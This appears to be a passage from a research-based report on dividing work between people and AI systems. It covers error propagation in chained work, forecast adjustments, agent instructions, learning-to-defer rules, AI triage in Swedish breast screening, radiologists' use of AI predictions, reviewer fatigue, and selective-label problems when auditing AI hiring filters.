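The treatment of ties also favours the AI. With a window of four, 6 of the 16 possible histories are ties under the AI's equal weights, but only 2 are under the human's recency weights. An AI that starts from four coin flips therefore settles into success 69% of the time, and a human 56%. Sen and Jakkaraju, however, describe the effect of ties as slight and identical for both.

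The finding about waste depends on what the human does after the AI. In the model, the human only continues the AI's chain and never chooses between finished options. A manager who reads 30 profiles and hires one person leaves 29 unused, but reading them may be how the manager found the right one. The model can't represent that benefit, so the finding has little bearing on shortlists. It is more relevant to tasks that build on earlier work, such as an analysis that continues from someone else's assumptions.

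### The merger test

Sen and Jakkaraju also tested the order on 33,860 mergers and acquisitions. The task was to predict how far a share price would move around the announcement, beyond what general market movements explain. They fitted statistical models to the earlier half of the deals, from 2008 to 2013, and used them to predict price movements for the later half, from 2014 to 2020.

In the expert-first design, a person used theory to choose five characteristics of the deals, and each model used three of them, which gives ten combinations. For each combination, the machine applied LASSO to the three characteristics and their three pairwise interactions. LASSO is a statistical method that shrinks the weights of less useful terms, often to zero. In the AI-first design, the machine applied LASSO to 28 terms, made up of all seven available variables and their 21 interactions. A third design,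 which the paper calls the novice, estimated 99 parameters without filtering any out.

Sen and Jakkaraju compared each design with a naive forecast that predicted the past average for every deal. The expert-first models' average error was 0.17% larger than the naive forecast's, the AI-first model's was 0.19% larger, and the unfiltered model's was 0.28% larger. Nine of the ten expert-first models beat the AI-first model, three of them by a statistically significant margin.

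No model beat the naive forecast, so an investor would have done better to ignore all the variables. The typical forecast missed by about 7.6 percentage points, and the expert-first models missed by only about 0.0015 points less than the AI-first one. For a company worth $1 billion, that is a difference of about $15,000 in an error of about $76 million.

No person chose anything in the AI-first design. Sen and Jakkaraju treat LASSO as a stand-in for managers who pick the most important variables, but LASSO is also the machine's contribution in the expert-first design. The comparison is therefore between running the same method on a short list of candidate terms and on a long one. Forecasts got worse as the number of terms grew. The naive forecast, which uses none, did best, followed by models with up to 6 terms, up to 28 terms, and 99 parameters. When the variables have little predictive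 value, a model that uses fewer of them is less likely to fit noise, whoever chose them.

A fairer test of expertise would hold the number of variables constant. Seven variables make 35 possible sets of three, and the expert's choices account for ten. If those ten predicted better than the other 25, the expert's knowledge would probably explain the difference. The nine wins also aren't independent evidence, since the models predict the same deals and any two share at least one characteristic.

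The third design is a poor match for the simulation, as Sen and Jakkaraju partly acknowledge. In the simulation, a weak human went first and the AI searched at random, but neither was true of the merger test. The test therefore adds very little support for the model, and none for the advice drawn from it about following weak people.

### Do language models repeat what they inherit?

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that errors in a real AI system's earlier work lead to more errors later. The researchers gave language models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less often the model got its hundredth update right. An update counted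 as right if the model added correctly to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the decline reflects new mistakes rather than old ones carried through the sum.

Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason before answering did not. This suggests that the equal-weight agent describes current systems poorly, at least for slips in simple arithmetic. A bad framing may be harder for a model to correct. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites 2025 research in which language models that took a wrong turn in a conversation didn't recover. As in the clinical trial where GPT-4 repeated the doctors' diagnoses, the model can follow every step correctly from a wrong starting point.

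AI can also improve weak human work. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied chains in which a short story was planned, drafted, and then reviewed and revised twice. They compared all-human and all-AI chains with mixed chains, where a person had one role and GPT-4 Turbo had the rest. In the mixed chains where a person wrote the draft, readers rated it about as creative as drafts from the all-human chains. Two rounds of AI revision then raised the ratings towards those of the all-AI stories. Under Sen and Jakkaraju's rule, the AI would not have improved a poor draft.

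The order still affected variety. Li and colleagues scored how different the stories were from others written to the same prompt. All-AI stories scored 0.19 and all-human stories scored 0.53. When a person wrote only the plan, the score was 0.36, and creativity was not detectably lower than in the all-AI chain. When a person only reviewed the AI's drafts, the score barely rose, to 0.21. When a person made only the revisions, the score was 0.40, the highest for a single human role, but those stories had the lowest average creativity of the mixed chains.

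Human plans lost little variety in later stages, while human drafts written from AI plans lost about twice as much. The participants were ordinary online workers, so their plans helped without any special expertise, probably because different people start from different ideas. That variety would be much more useful to a company that wants twenty distinct product concepts than to one that needs a single correct tax return.

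### What to ask people for

Even when the AI is the better forecaster, a person's forecast can contain information that the AI lacks. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) studies two ways to collect that information as an input to an algorithm. One is to ask the person for a direct forecast, such as how many units a shop will sell next week. The other is to ask how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for something only the person knows about, such as a street festival outside the shop.

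The second question asks for less, and a simplified version of the problem shows why that helps:

direct forecast = public part + private part + error on the public part + error on the private part

adjustment = private part + error on the private part

The public part is what the algorithm can work out from its own data. The algorithm can subtract that part from the direct forecast, but it can't subtract the manager's error in estimating it. Suppose local events typically change sales by 10 units, so the algorithm alone misses by about 10. Suppose also that the manager's typical error is 10 units on the public part and 5 on the private part, and that the two errors are independent. If the algorithm gives the manager's input the best possible weight, it misses by about 7.5 units when that input is the direct forecast and 4.5 when it is the adjustment.

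The advantage disappears if the manager processes the public data without random error, because the algorithm can then recover the private part equally well from either answer. It also shrinks if the manager is poor at judging local events. If the manager's typical error on those events were 20 units instead of 5, the algorithm would miss by about 9.1 units with the direct forecast and 8.9 with the adjustment. Ibrahim and colleagues proved the general results in stylized models and found support for them in experiments with students and online workers.

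Companies more often let people adjust the forecast afterwards. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, these adjustments can improve accuracy when they add important information. They do harm when they reflect optimism or office politics, or when they repeat something the software has already taken into account. If the forecast already includes the usual December rise in sales, a manager who adds 20% for Christmas counts that rise twice.

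Asking Ibrahim and colleagues' question makes that mistake less likely, but the manager has to know what data the algorithm uses. Putting the adjustment in before the final forecast also lets the algorithm learn from past results how much weight to give the manager's adjustments, whereas a manager who changes the forecast at the end usually sets that weight alone.

An organization can also test whether its experts know anything its algorithm doesn't. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* proposes looking at cases the algorithm can't tell apart. Suppose the recorded details of 200 loan applicants give an algorithm no way to separate them, so it predicts the same chance of repaying for each. A loan officer rates half of them as good risks. If 90 of those repay and only 70 of the others do, the officer is drawing on something the algorithm doesn't have. If 80 repay in each group, the ratings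 add nothing for applicants of this kind, and the algorithm can leave them out while still using the officer's judgment for other kinds.

Software can now take over some of the adjusting. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a language model revises a statistical forecast but has to support each change with evidence. The model could presumably find a festival listed on a public website, but it couldn't find out that a customer had privately mentioned being about to cancel unless someone had written it down.

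### Who should write the instructions

Language models have made the third kind of human input much more common. Sen and Jakkaraju contrast an analyst who tells a model exactly which regression to run with one who asks it to analyse some data and then picks from the results. Studies of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, have begun to measure how much the quality of such instructions matters.

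*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) reports how OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra did on 40 proof tasks with prompts that imitated different users. It passed 9 with no extra guidance, 9 with general directions of the kind a student might give, 14 with an "engineer" prompt that reduced errors in execution, and 22 with an "expert" prompt. The expert prompt explained how the particular problem had been constructed and gave a strategy for solving it, so the result shows how much the right information helps but is weaker evidence of how often a real expert would have it.

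In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems reusable instructions for whole classes of tasks, along with scripts and reference material. On 87 tasks in fields such as finance and cybersecurity, instructions selected by experts raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. When three of the systems wrote their own instructions first and then started the task afresh, their success rates were 8 to 12 percentage points lower than with no instructions.

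Amplified error accounts for some of that fall. In one task, the AI's instructions stated confidently that a 3D scan used millimetres, and in both trials the AI followed them and gave an answer 1,000 times too large or too small. The researchers later changed the marking to accept millimetres too, so this example is weaker evidence than it seems. In 10 of the 12 attempts that the researchers examined for two of the systems, the AI never opened its instructions. The experiment therefore tested a clumsy handoff as well as the quality of the AI's advice.

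The benefit of the expert-selected instructions is probably smaller on ordinary work, because the researchers rejected candidate tasks where instructions made no measurable difference. The longest, most comprehensive instructions raised success by less than one percentage point, compared with about 19 points for the most compact, although only five tasks had instructions that long.

People may not keep this advantage. Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2026), in *SkillAxe*, had AI systems diagnose and revise their own instructions, which closed 47% to 67% of the gap with human-written ones. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), the system of the same name was tested on the tasks its own instructions covered, and scored 85.2% with those instructions and 81.2% with human ones. Two other agents, Codex and Claude Code, did slightly worse with their own instructions than with human ones. AI can apparently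 write useful instructions if it can test and correct them.

Human instructions add little when the AI already knows what they contain. Software teams often keep a file that explains a project's conventions to AI coding agents. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no measurable effect of such files on correctness in 288 runs, although the experiment couldn't rule out effects of up to 10 percentage points for one agent and 15 for the other. The agents failed because they couldn't carry out the task, and more knowledge of the project wouldn't have helped. The paper also cites a similar null result from *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) and other research in which the files made agents faster. So people writing instructions can usefully ask what they know that the AI doesn't, which is close to the question Ibrahim and colleagues ask of forecasters.

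### Experts and novices with the same agent

Prompts that imitate an expert leave out how real experts spend their time. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use the same AI agent to build a model that predicted which employees would leave. Participants had 30 minutes, and the data didn't record who had left, as the written brief stated, so they had to construct a substitute.

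Left to itself, the agent tended to build this substitute from the same data it used for prediction. For example, it might label people who work long hours as likely to leave, then train a model that predicts leaving from long hours. The model's accuracy would look excellent, but would only show that it had recovered the definition behind the labels. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw.

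The eight participants with more data-science expertise tended to break up the problem and question the agent's assumptions. The twelve novices more often pasted in the brief and accepted the agent's output. Experts scored 59% for the validity of their work and 51% for understanding what they had built, compared with 50% and 22% for novices. But the novices' work scored about 15 percentage points higher for completeness. With only 20 people, the difference in validity could easily be chance, and Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies.

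The time limit probably made the experts look less productive than they would be in ordinary work, since the company had originally given job candidates several days to do this task without AI. Still, many managers judge work after half an hour, and they would see a finished report from the novice and an unfinished one from the expert. They would have to check how the model defined leaving to find out which was worth more.

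*Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), an earlier study of software developers, found a similar benefit from expert input. Developers who gave an agent expert knowledge resolved 14 of 22 issues, while those who didn't resolved 2 of 7. The difference could be chance, and developers may have had more to offer on the issues that were easier to fix. *A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building* (2025), however, reports that its system scored highest when people guided only the early work and automation then took over, ahead of both full automation and human guidance at every stage.

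Expertise also has no effect if the expert doesn't use it. Three of the eight experts in Ma and colleagues' study scored zero for understanding. One had handed the whole task to three AI subagents without looking at their intermediate work, and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

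## When should a case be passed on, and who should decide that?

Many organizations don't fix one order for all their work. They let one party settle the cases it can handle and pass the rest to the other. A bank's software might approve most loan applications within seconds and send the doubtful ones to a loan officer, in which case somebody has to define "doubtful". The usual rule is to pass a case on if:

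AI's expected loss > human's expected loss + cost of the human's time

An expected loss is the sum of the costs of each possible mistake, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a hospital's AI checks chest X-rays for pneumonia. A missed pneumonia costs $1,000, a false alarm costs $500, and a radiologist's reading costs $10. The AI estimates a 30% chance of pneumonia on one scan. Clearing the scan has an expected loss of $300 (30% of $1,000), which is better than the $350 (70% of $500) for raising the alarm.

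The radiologist misses 20% of pneumonias and raises a false alarm on 10% of healthy patients. On scans like this one, the misses cost $60 on average and the false alarms $35. Reading the scan costs another $10, which brings the total to $105, so the AI should pass the scan on.

If a scan has a 2% chance of pneumonia, having the AI clear it costs $20 on average. Having the radiologist read it would cost $53, nearly all of it from false alarms, even if the radiologist's time were free. With these figures, the AI should pass a scan to the radiologist when it estimates the chance of pneumonia at between about 7% and 68%. This range is closer to 0% than to 100% mainly because a miss costs more than a false alarm.

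The rule works only if the AI's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the scans it rates at 30% really show pneumonia. If 20% of the scans it rates at 2% really showed pneumonia, the AI would lose an average of $200 on each one it kept, compared with $90 for a radiologist, including the cost of the reading. The AI would still keep them all because it estimates the risk at only 2%.

The hospital also has to know how accurate its radiologists are on the scans the AI would pass on, which may be lower than their overall accuracy. If they missed half the pneumonias among the 30% scans and raised false alarms on 40% of the healthy patients, their expected loss, including the reading, would be $300, the same as the AI's, so the hospital would gain nothing by passing those scans on.

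### Training an AI to defer

The oldest approach is to let software abstain when its confidence is low, regardless of who would receive the case. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace this idea to Chow in 1957. In 2018, Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, in which the AI also considers the particular expert's strengths and biases. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag introduced a training method that provably leads to the right rule when there is no charge for the expert's time. Under that rule, the AI defers if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the AI's best answer.

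Their method needs a set of past cases with both the correct answer and the expert's answer. The model divides 100% between the possible answers and one extra option, "defer". Training then minimizes a penalty on each case:

penalty = −log(share on the correct answer) − log(share on "defer"), with the second term only if the expert was right

The penalty pushes the model to give a larger share to the correct answer in every case, and to deferring whenever the expert got the case right. With enough data, each option's share becomes proportional to how often that option is right. Suppose that for one kind of case the three possible answers are correct 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the expert is right 70% of the time. These figures add up to 170%, so dividing each by 170% gives shares of roughly 35%, 18%, 6% and 41%. Deferring has the largest share, so the model passes the case on.

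Later versions also account for the expert's time and choose among several experts. In one test in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), the penalty for each consultation was a twentieth of the penalty for a mistake, and three simulated experts each specialized in different kinds of image. The system learned to send images to the more suitable experts instead of spreading them evenly.

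For an ordinary company, collecting the data is probably the main obstacle. The company has to record the expert's answers on all kinds of cases, including easy ones that the expert will never see once the system is running. It may have to do this again if its staff changes.

### Who passes cases on better?

People can also do the sorting, keeping the cases they can handle and passing the rest to the AI. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, by Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, compared this with the AI passing cases to people, using 449 online workers in 2018. The task was to identify what was in 100 photographs, with ten options for each. A Google image classifier got 77 right.

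| Arrangement | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 72% |
| People may pass images to the AI | 74% |
| AI alone | 77% |
| AI may pass images to people | 87% |

People who could pass images on knew how accurate the AI was overall, but they couldn't see its answer. They did not do detectably better than people working alone, and they did worse than the AI.

The AI passed an image to a person if its confidence in its best answer was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. It had no information about which images people found easy. This crude rule worked because the AI's confidence was about right on average and because people could often identify the images that it couldn't. Choosing correctly between the AI and the person every time would have given 89.9% accuracy, so the rule achieved more than three quarters of the possible improvement over the AI alone. Only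 3 of the 146 people paired with the AI made the result worse than the AI's alone.

A follow-up with 453 workers examined why people did so badly. Everyone rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group was advised to pass any image rated below 4 to the AI, and for another group the software did so automatically. The share of images passed on rose from 13% to about a third, so people weren't refusing to use the AI. But accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7% with the advice and 77.5% with the automatic rule, which is about what the AI scored alone.

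People handed over the images they felt unsure about, but among hard images, feeling unsure had almost nothing to do with being wrong. People were about as confident on images that a fifth of them could identify as on images that three fifths could. Fügener and colleagues call this a lack of metaknowledge, meaning knowledge of what one knows. This could happen with photographs of dogs because someone who has never heard of a similar breed has no reason to hesitate. In a later experiment, showing people the correct answer after every image didn't improve their choices about what to hand over.

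The participants were online workers looking at everyday pictures. Experts may know their limits better, though the researchers cite evidence that training does little to improve metaknowledge. The AI also kept its advantage when the images were blurrier. Its accuracy fell to 54%, but passing on the images where its confidence was below 50% raised the combined score by nine points.

So the AI is often the better party to apply the rule, if someone has checked its confidence against real outcomes. Not all current language models provide a confidence score as convenient as an image classifier's. In a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) took the probability that GPT-4o gave to "true" rather than "false", grouped thousands of statements by that probability, and replaced it with the share of statements in each group that were true.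 A company could do the same if it had enough cases with known answers.

### AI triage in Swedish breast screening

MASAI, a large Swedish trial, tested AI sorting in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports the final results for 105,934 women. The researchers randomly assigned them to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan. In the AI-supported group, the AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

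The AI therefore never settled a case alone. It decided how much human attention each scan received. This is a cautious form of deferral, because a mistake by the AI meant that one person read the scan instead of two.

| Result | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
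| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, and in both groups 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear. The main question was whether more cancers would appear between screenings, since these are often more aggressive. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports a 12% reduction in these cancers, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they did. This is good evidence that using one reader instead of two on most scans was safe, but it doesn't establish that the change reduced cancers between screenings.

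The rise in the share of cancers found at screening also needs careful interpretation, because screening with AI found 76 more cancers but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers at the start. Without AI, some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced after the follow-up ended, and others might never have caused harm.

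The trial also can't separate the effect of the sorting from the effect of the marks on the scans. The extra detection may well have come from the marks, while the sorting saved the work. A hospital that bought only the sorting might therefore save work without detecting more.

The cut-off also depends on the software version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7, apparently the one MASAI used, with a newer one. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. But both gave a 10 to only about 45% of the cancers that appeared between screenings. Some of these may not have been visible yet. Still, a second reader is most useful for cancers that the first would miss, and fewer than half of the cancers that had escaped screening would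 be sent to one based on their score.

### Why showing everyone the prediction did less than expected

A hospital could avoid sorting cases by giving every radiologist the AI's prediction on every scan. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays from 324 patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have. Each answer was judged against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

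The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its predictions moved their estimates towards them by 18% of the usual gap, but their diagnoses were no better on average and took about 4% longer. The clinical history did bring their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' opinion, so people had useful information that the AI lacked.

The average combines two opposite effects. Predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when it was unsure. Someone who used the predictions correctly might gain nothing from an uncertain one, but would not do worse on average.

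Agarwal and colleagues explain the harm with a model of how radiologists revise their estimates. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

new log-odds = *d* × own log-odds + *b* × evidence from the AI

For a radiologist who updates correctly, *d* and *b* are both 1, and the evidence from the AI includes only what it adds to the radiologist's own reading. The estimates were 0.88 for *d* and 0.26 for *b*, so radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Underweighting alone can't explain the harm, because someone who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction.

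The harm comes from correlation neglect, because the radiologist treats the AI's estimate as new evidence even though both read the same image. Suppose a condition is present in 10% of scans. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 15%, and the AI, seeing the same shadow, puts it at 30%. Because 30% is three times the usual rate, the radiologist takes it as a new reason for concern and raises the estimate. But the radiologist's 15% already accounted for the shadow. It might even be mildly reassuring that the AI's estimate was no higher than 30%.

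The researchers therefore favour assigning each case to either the AI or a radiologist. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, seeing its prediction improved radiologists' answers, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did better without it. Radiologists using the AI took as long as those working unaided, and using both was seldom better than using the AI or a radiologist alone. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since urged a "division of labor" between AI and radiologists in a commentary, which Radiology Business describes in *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

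How cases are divided between people and the AI depends on the cost of a mistake. When a human reading cost $10, the best policy for one common finding gave the AI almost every case if a missed diagnosis cost less than $100. If a missed diagnosis cost enough, people took part in 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI can apply the policy, but whoever sets the cost of a missed diagnosis largely decides how many cases people will see.

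This result may not apply to every hospital. The AI dated from 2019, and the researchers would have counted it as wrong if it detected something that all five specialists had missed. About 48% of the radiologists improved with its help, so training or a better display might make it useful to combine AI with radiologists. The researchers also calculated the best policy from the experiment's data but didn't test it with radiologists.

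One compromise is to show the AI's prediction only when it is likely to be worth the interruption. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) points out that advice can improve a decision only if it contradicts the person, and that experts spend considerable time resolving contradictions. Suppose a mistake on a yes-or-no decision costs $100, resolving a disagreement costs $10, and the person gives way half the time, whether or not the AI is right. If the AI is right in 80% of such disagreements, showing its prediction reduces the cost of mistakes by $30 on average, which is more than the $10 spent resolving the disagreement. If it is right in 55%, the reduction is only $5, so the software should not show the prediction. The researchers' system, which also learns how readily each person accepts advice, did well in simulations based on human behaviour.

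### A tested division of labour

The fact-checking experiment also tested its recommended design on new participants. Its first stage measured how often people classified a statement correctly after seeing each level of AI confidence. When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, people were right 62% of the time, so they improved on the AI's estimate. When the AI gave a chance below 33% or above 69%, people would have been right more often if they had followed it. Based on these figures, the best design lets the AI decide the cases where it is confident and passes the rest to people.

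About 2,000 people then worked under several designs. The times below are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw.

| Design | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |
| AI settles confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
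| AI settles confident cases, people decide the rest and see its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI was more accurate than leaving them all to either one, and it took less than half the human time of having people decide everything. Showing people the AI's estimates on the cases they received made no detectable difference. Once the AI has kept its high-confidence cases, its estimates on the rest contain little information that could help people decide.

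Like the radiologists, the participants gave the AI too little weight, but apparently for a different reason. They interpreted its estimates about correctly but trusted their own too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Something similar happened with the photographs, and this is another reason not to let people choose which cases to keep.

Better AI reduces the gain from dividing the work. The researchers estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best design would still pass a substantial share of statements to people, though much less than with GPT-4o, but it would be barely more accurate than the AI alone. The people in the experiment were members of the public checking claims from Wikipedia. Specialists with information of their own would presumably remain useful for longer.

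### What is left for the reviewers

The party that goes first chooses which cases the other sees, so reviewers in such a system get few easy ones, and their workload falls by less than the number of cases does. In the fact-checking experiment, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was completely unsure. Suppose an office has 1,000 cases, half of which take three minutes and half five. If the AI takes over the easy half, the office saves 37.5% of its staff time rather than 50%. The average time per case rises from four minutes to five, so reviewers who used to finish 15 cases an hour can now finish only 12. MASAI's 44% figure is also based on the number of readings rather than the hours spent on them.

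Harder work may also tire people sooner. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy mammograms they correctly cleared fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after interpreting 162 cases in a day, when the usual number was about 50.

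If people tire, the rule at the start of this section leaves out a cost. Passing on one case makes the reviewer slightly less accurate on the next, so the AI should pass a case on only if:

AI's expected loss > human's expected loss + cost of the human's time + harm to later cases

Zhang and colleagues simulate people whose accuracy changes as they handle more cases. In one example, a person starts at 90% accuracy, improves briefly while warming up, drops to 85% after handling three eighths of the session's cases, and then declines towards 70%. The system learns when to pass cases to the person and keeps the number it passes on between a lower and an upper limit. It beat methods that assume constant accuracy, though only with simulated people. The simulation treats every case as equally tiring and assumes nobody recovers before the next session, so it may understate the effect of a run of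 hard cases and overlook the benefit of a break.

The system that Mou and colleagues propose tracks the reviewer's recent results instead of assuming a fatigue curve, so it can adapt to someone who tires before lunch and recovers afterwards. But it learns whether the reviewer was right only on the cases it passes on, and only if somebody checks them soon enough. If it stops sending cases to a tired reviewer, it also stops getting evidence that the reviewer has recovered.

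The 87% in the photograph experiment doesn't include any such effect, because the people in that arrangement classified all 100 images, easy ones included, and the researchers worked out afterwards which answers the AI would have asked for. Fügener and colleagues suggest that people might enjoy being spared the routine images and find the difficult ones stimulating. That is plausible for a while, but the experiment didn't test it, since nobody worked only on difficult images.

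When human reviewers are tired late in a long session, the best choice may be to let the AI decide a hard case that it would have passed to a person in the morning. An organization that does this has to accept that the AI could decide one application and a person an identical one because of the time of day.

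## How does the first stage change what the organization can learn?

A company can see how applicants do in the job only if it hires them. In the example with 1,000 applicants, 90 get through both the AI and the human. The company doesn't find out how the other 910 would have done, although 28 of them are suitable, including 10 the AI rejected.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem. Its example was bail, where a judge must release a defendant before the court can find out whether they would return. Medical statisticians had studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since at least 1983. Only some patients get the test that settles a diagnosis, so a study of those patients can misjudge how accurate another test is (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026).

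A company's records can even make a worse filter look better. Of the 90 people hired now, 72 are suitable, or 80%. Suppose a new version of the software passes only half of the suitable applicants and 5% of the unsuitable ones. After the human review, the company hires 40 suitable people and four or five unsuitable ones, so the share of suitable hires rises to about 90%. The records don't show that the software now rejects 50 suitable people instead of 10.

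Retraining the software on those records can make the problem permanent. If it has passed only people with degrees, its next training set contains nobody without one, so it can't learn whether a degree matters. A manager could also wrongly conclude that a useful test doesn't work, because when everyone the company hired has a high score, the remaining differences in score may predict very little.

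### Comparisons that don't need the missing outcomes

Some methods work around the missing outcomes by using differences in how strict people are. Lakkaraju and colleagues call their method contraction. Suppose a company assigns applicants to recruiters at random, and one recruiter passes 30 in every 100 while a stricter one passes 20. The company knows how the lenient recruiter's 30 turned out. It can use the software to remove the ten with the lowest ratings, then compare the remaining 20 with the strict recruiter's 20. This tests how well the software rejects people, but not whether it would have found good applicants among the 70 the lenient recruiter turned down. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the same differences to work out when the missing outcomes can be inferred, since one person might have passed an applicant whom another rejected.

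D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem at a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when the AI would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, but there was no such record when the AI would have approved a loan that the officer had refused.

A randomized trial can solve part of this problem, as D'Amour explains in discussing a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues. Suppose managers with AI advice handle 500 randomly assigned applicants and managers without it handle another 500. The managers with AI hire 40 suitable people, and those without it hire 32. Because assignment was random, both groups started with about the same number of suitable applicants, so the managers with AI rejected about 8 fewer of them. The organization can estimate this difference without knowing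 how many suitable people either group rejected in total.

The trial can't give an exact figure for the AI working alone, because the AI might accept people whom every manager would reject. If there are 100 such people, anywhere from none to all of them could be suitable.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes can overstate how well a system works. But they show that a company can sometimes improve its algorithm without knowing the missing outcomes. Their method tests whether any possible set of missing outcomes would make the current algorithm's balance of accuracy and fairness the best available. If none would, it constructs an alternative that is more accurate for both groups it compares and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

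### Auditing the people the AI rejected

The most direct remedy is to audit the AI by sending the human a random sample of the applicants it rejects. If the company samples 5% of the 730 rejected applicants, the human gets about 37 extra applications, with an average of 0.5 suitable people among them. Roughly 60% of such audits would include no suitable people. If the AI were rejecting 20 suitable people instead of 10, about 35% of audits would still include none.

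An audit that finds no errors proves little. As a rule of thumb, if a random sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. For a sample of 37 people, that limit is about 8%, or 59 of the 730. The company could therefore find no errors even if its software was rejecting more than half of all the suitable applicants.

The company also needs a way to tell who is suitable. The human passes 80% of suitable applicants and 10% of unsuitable ones, so they would approve about four of the 37, nearly all of them unsuitable. If the company counted every approval as a mistake by the AI, it would estimate that the software wrongly rejects 80 people in each round, when the true number is 10. Someone who knew the human's error rates could correct for them, but in a sample of 37 the correction would be smaller than the noise. A paid work trial would be a better check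 but would cost more.

Larger samples give more precise estimates but cost more. Having the human read all 730 rejected applications would cost $14,600, compared with $5,500 for the whole AI-to-human sequence. The company could spread the same cost over 20 rounds of hiring by auditing 5% of rejections each time. If it had a perfect test of suitability and found 10 suitable people in total, the true average number of suitable people rejected per round would probably be between 5 and 18. That is precise enough to be useful, but it assumes that the software, the jobs and the applicants stay much the same for 20 rounds.

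The company can find more errors by sampling near the cut-off. Suppose 6 of the 10 suitable people are among the 100 rejected applicants with the highest scores. An audit of 37 people from that group would find about two of them, compared with an average of 0.5 for a random audit of all 730 rejected applicants. But it would miss the other four, whom the AI scored far too low, and those may be the most informative mistakes. A mixed audit could take 27 people from the top 100 and 10 from the other 630. Each suitable person found in the top 100 would then add about 4 to the estimated total, while each one found among the other 630 would add 63, so the estimate would depend heavily on chance.

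Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, propose choosing people to learn from instead of drawing them at random. Ordinary screening software ranks applicants by their predicted chance of being hired if the firm interviews them. The exploring version adds an allowance for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + allowance for uncertainty

If two applicants have the same predicted chance, the software gives priority to the one who resembles fewer past interviewees. The result of that applicant's interview makes the software's predictions for similar people less uncertain.

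The researchers tested both versions on past applications for consulting, finance and data jobs at a Fortune 500 company. They estimate that the firm would have hired 32% of the people the ordinary software chose for interview and 27% of those the exploring version chose, compared with 10% of those the recruiters chose. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 4.2% of the ordinary software's choices, 24.3% of the exploring version's and 9.4% of the recruiters'.

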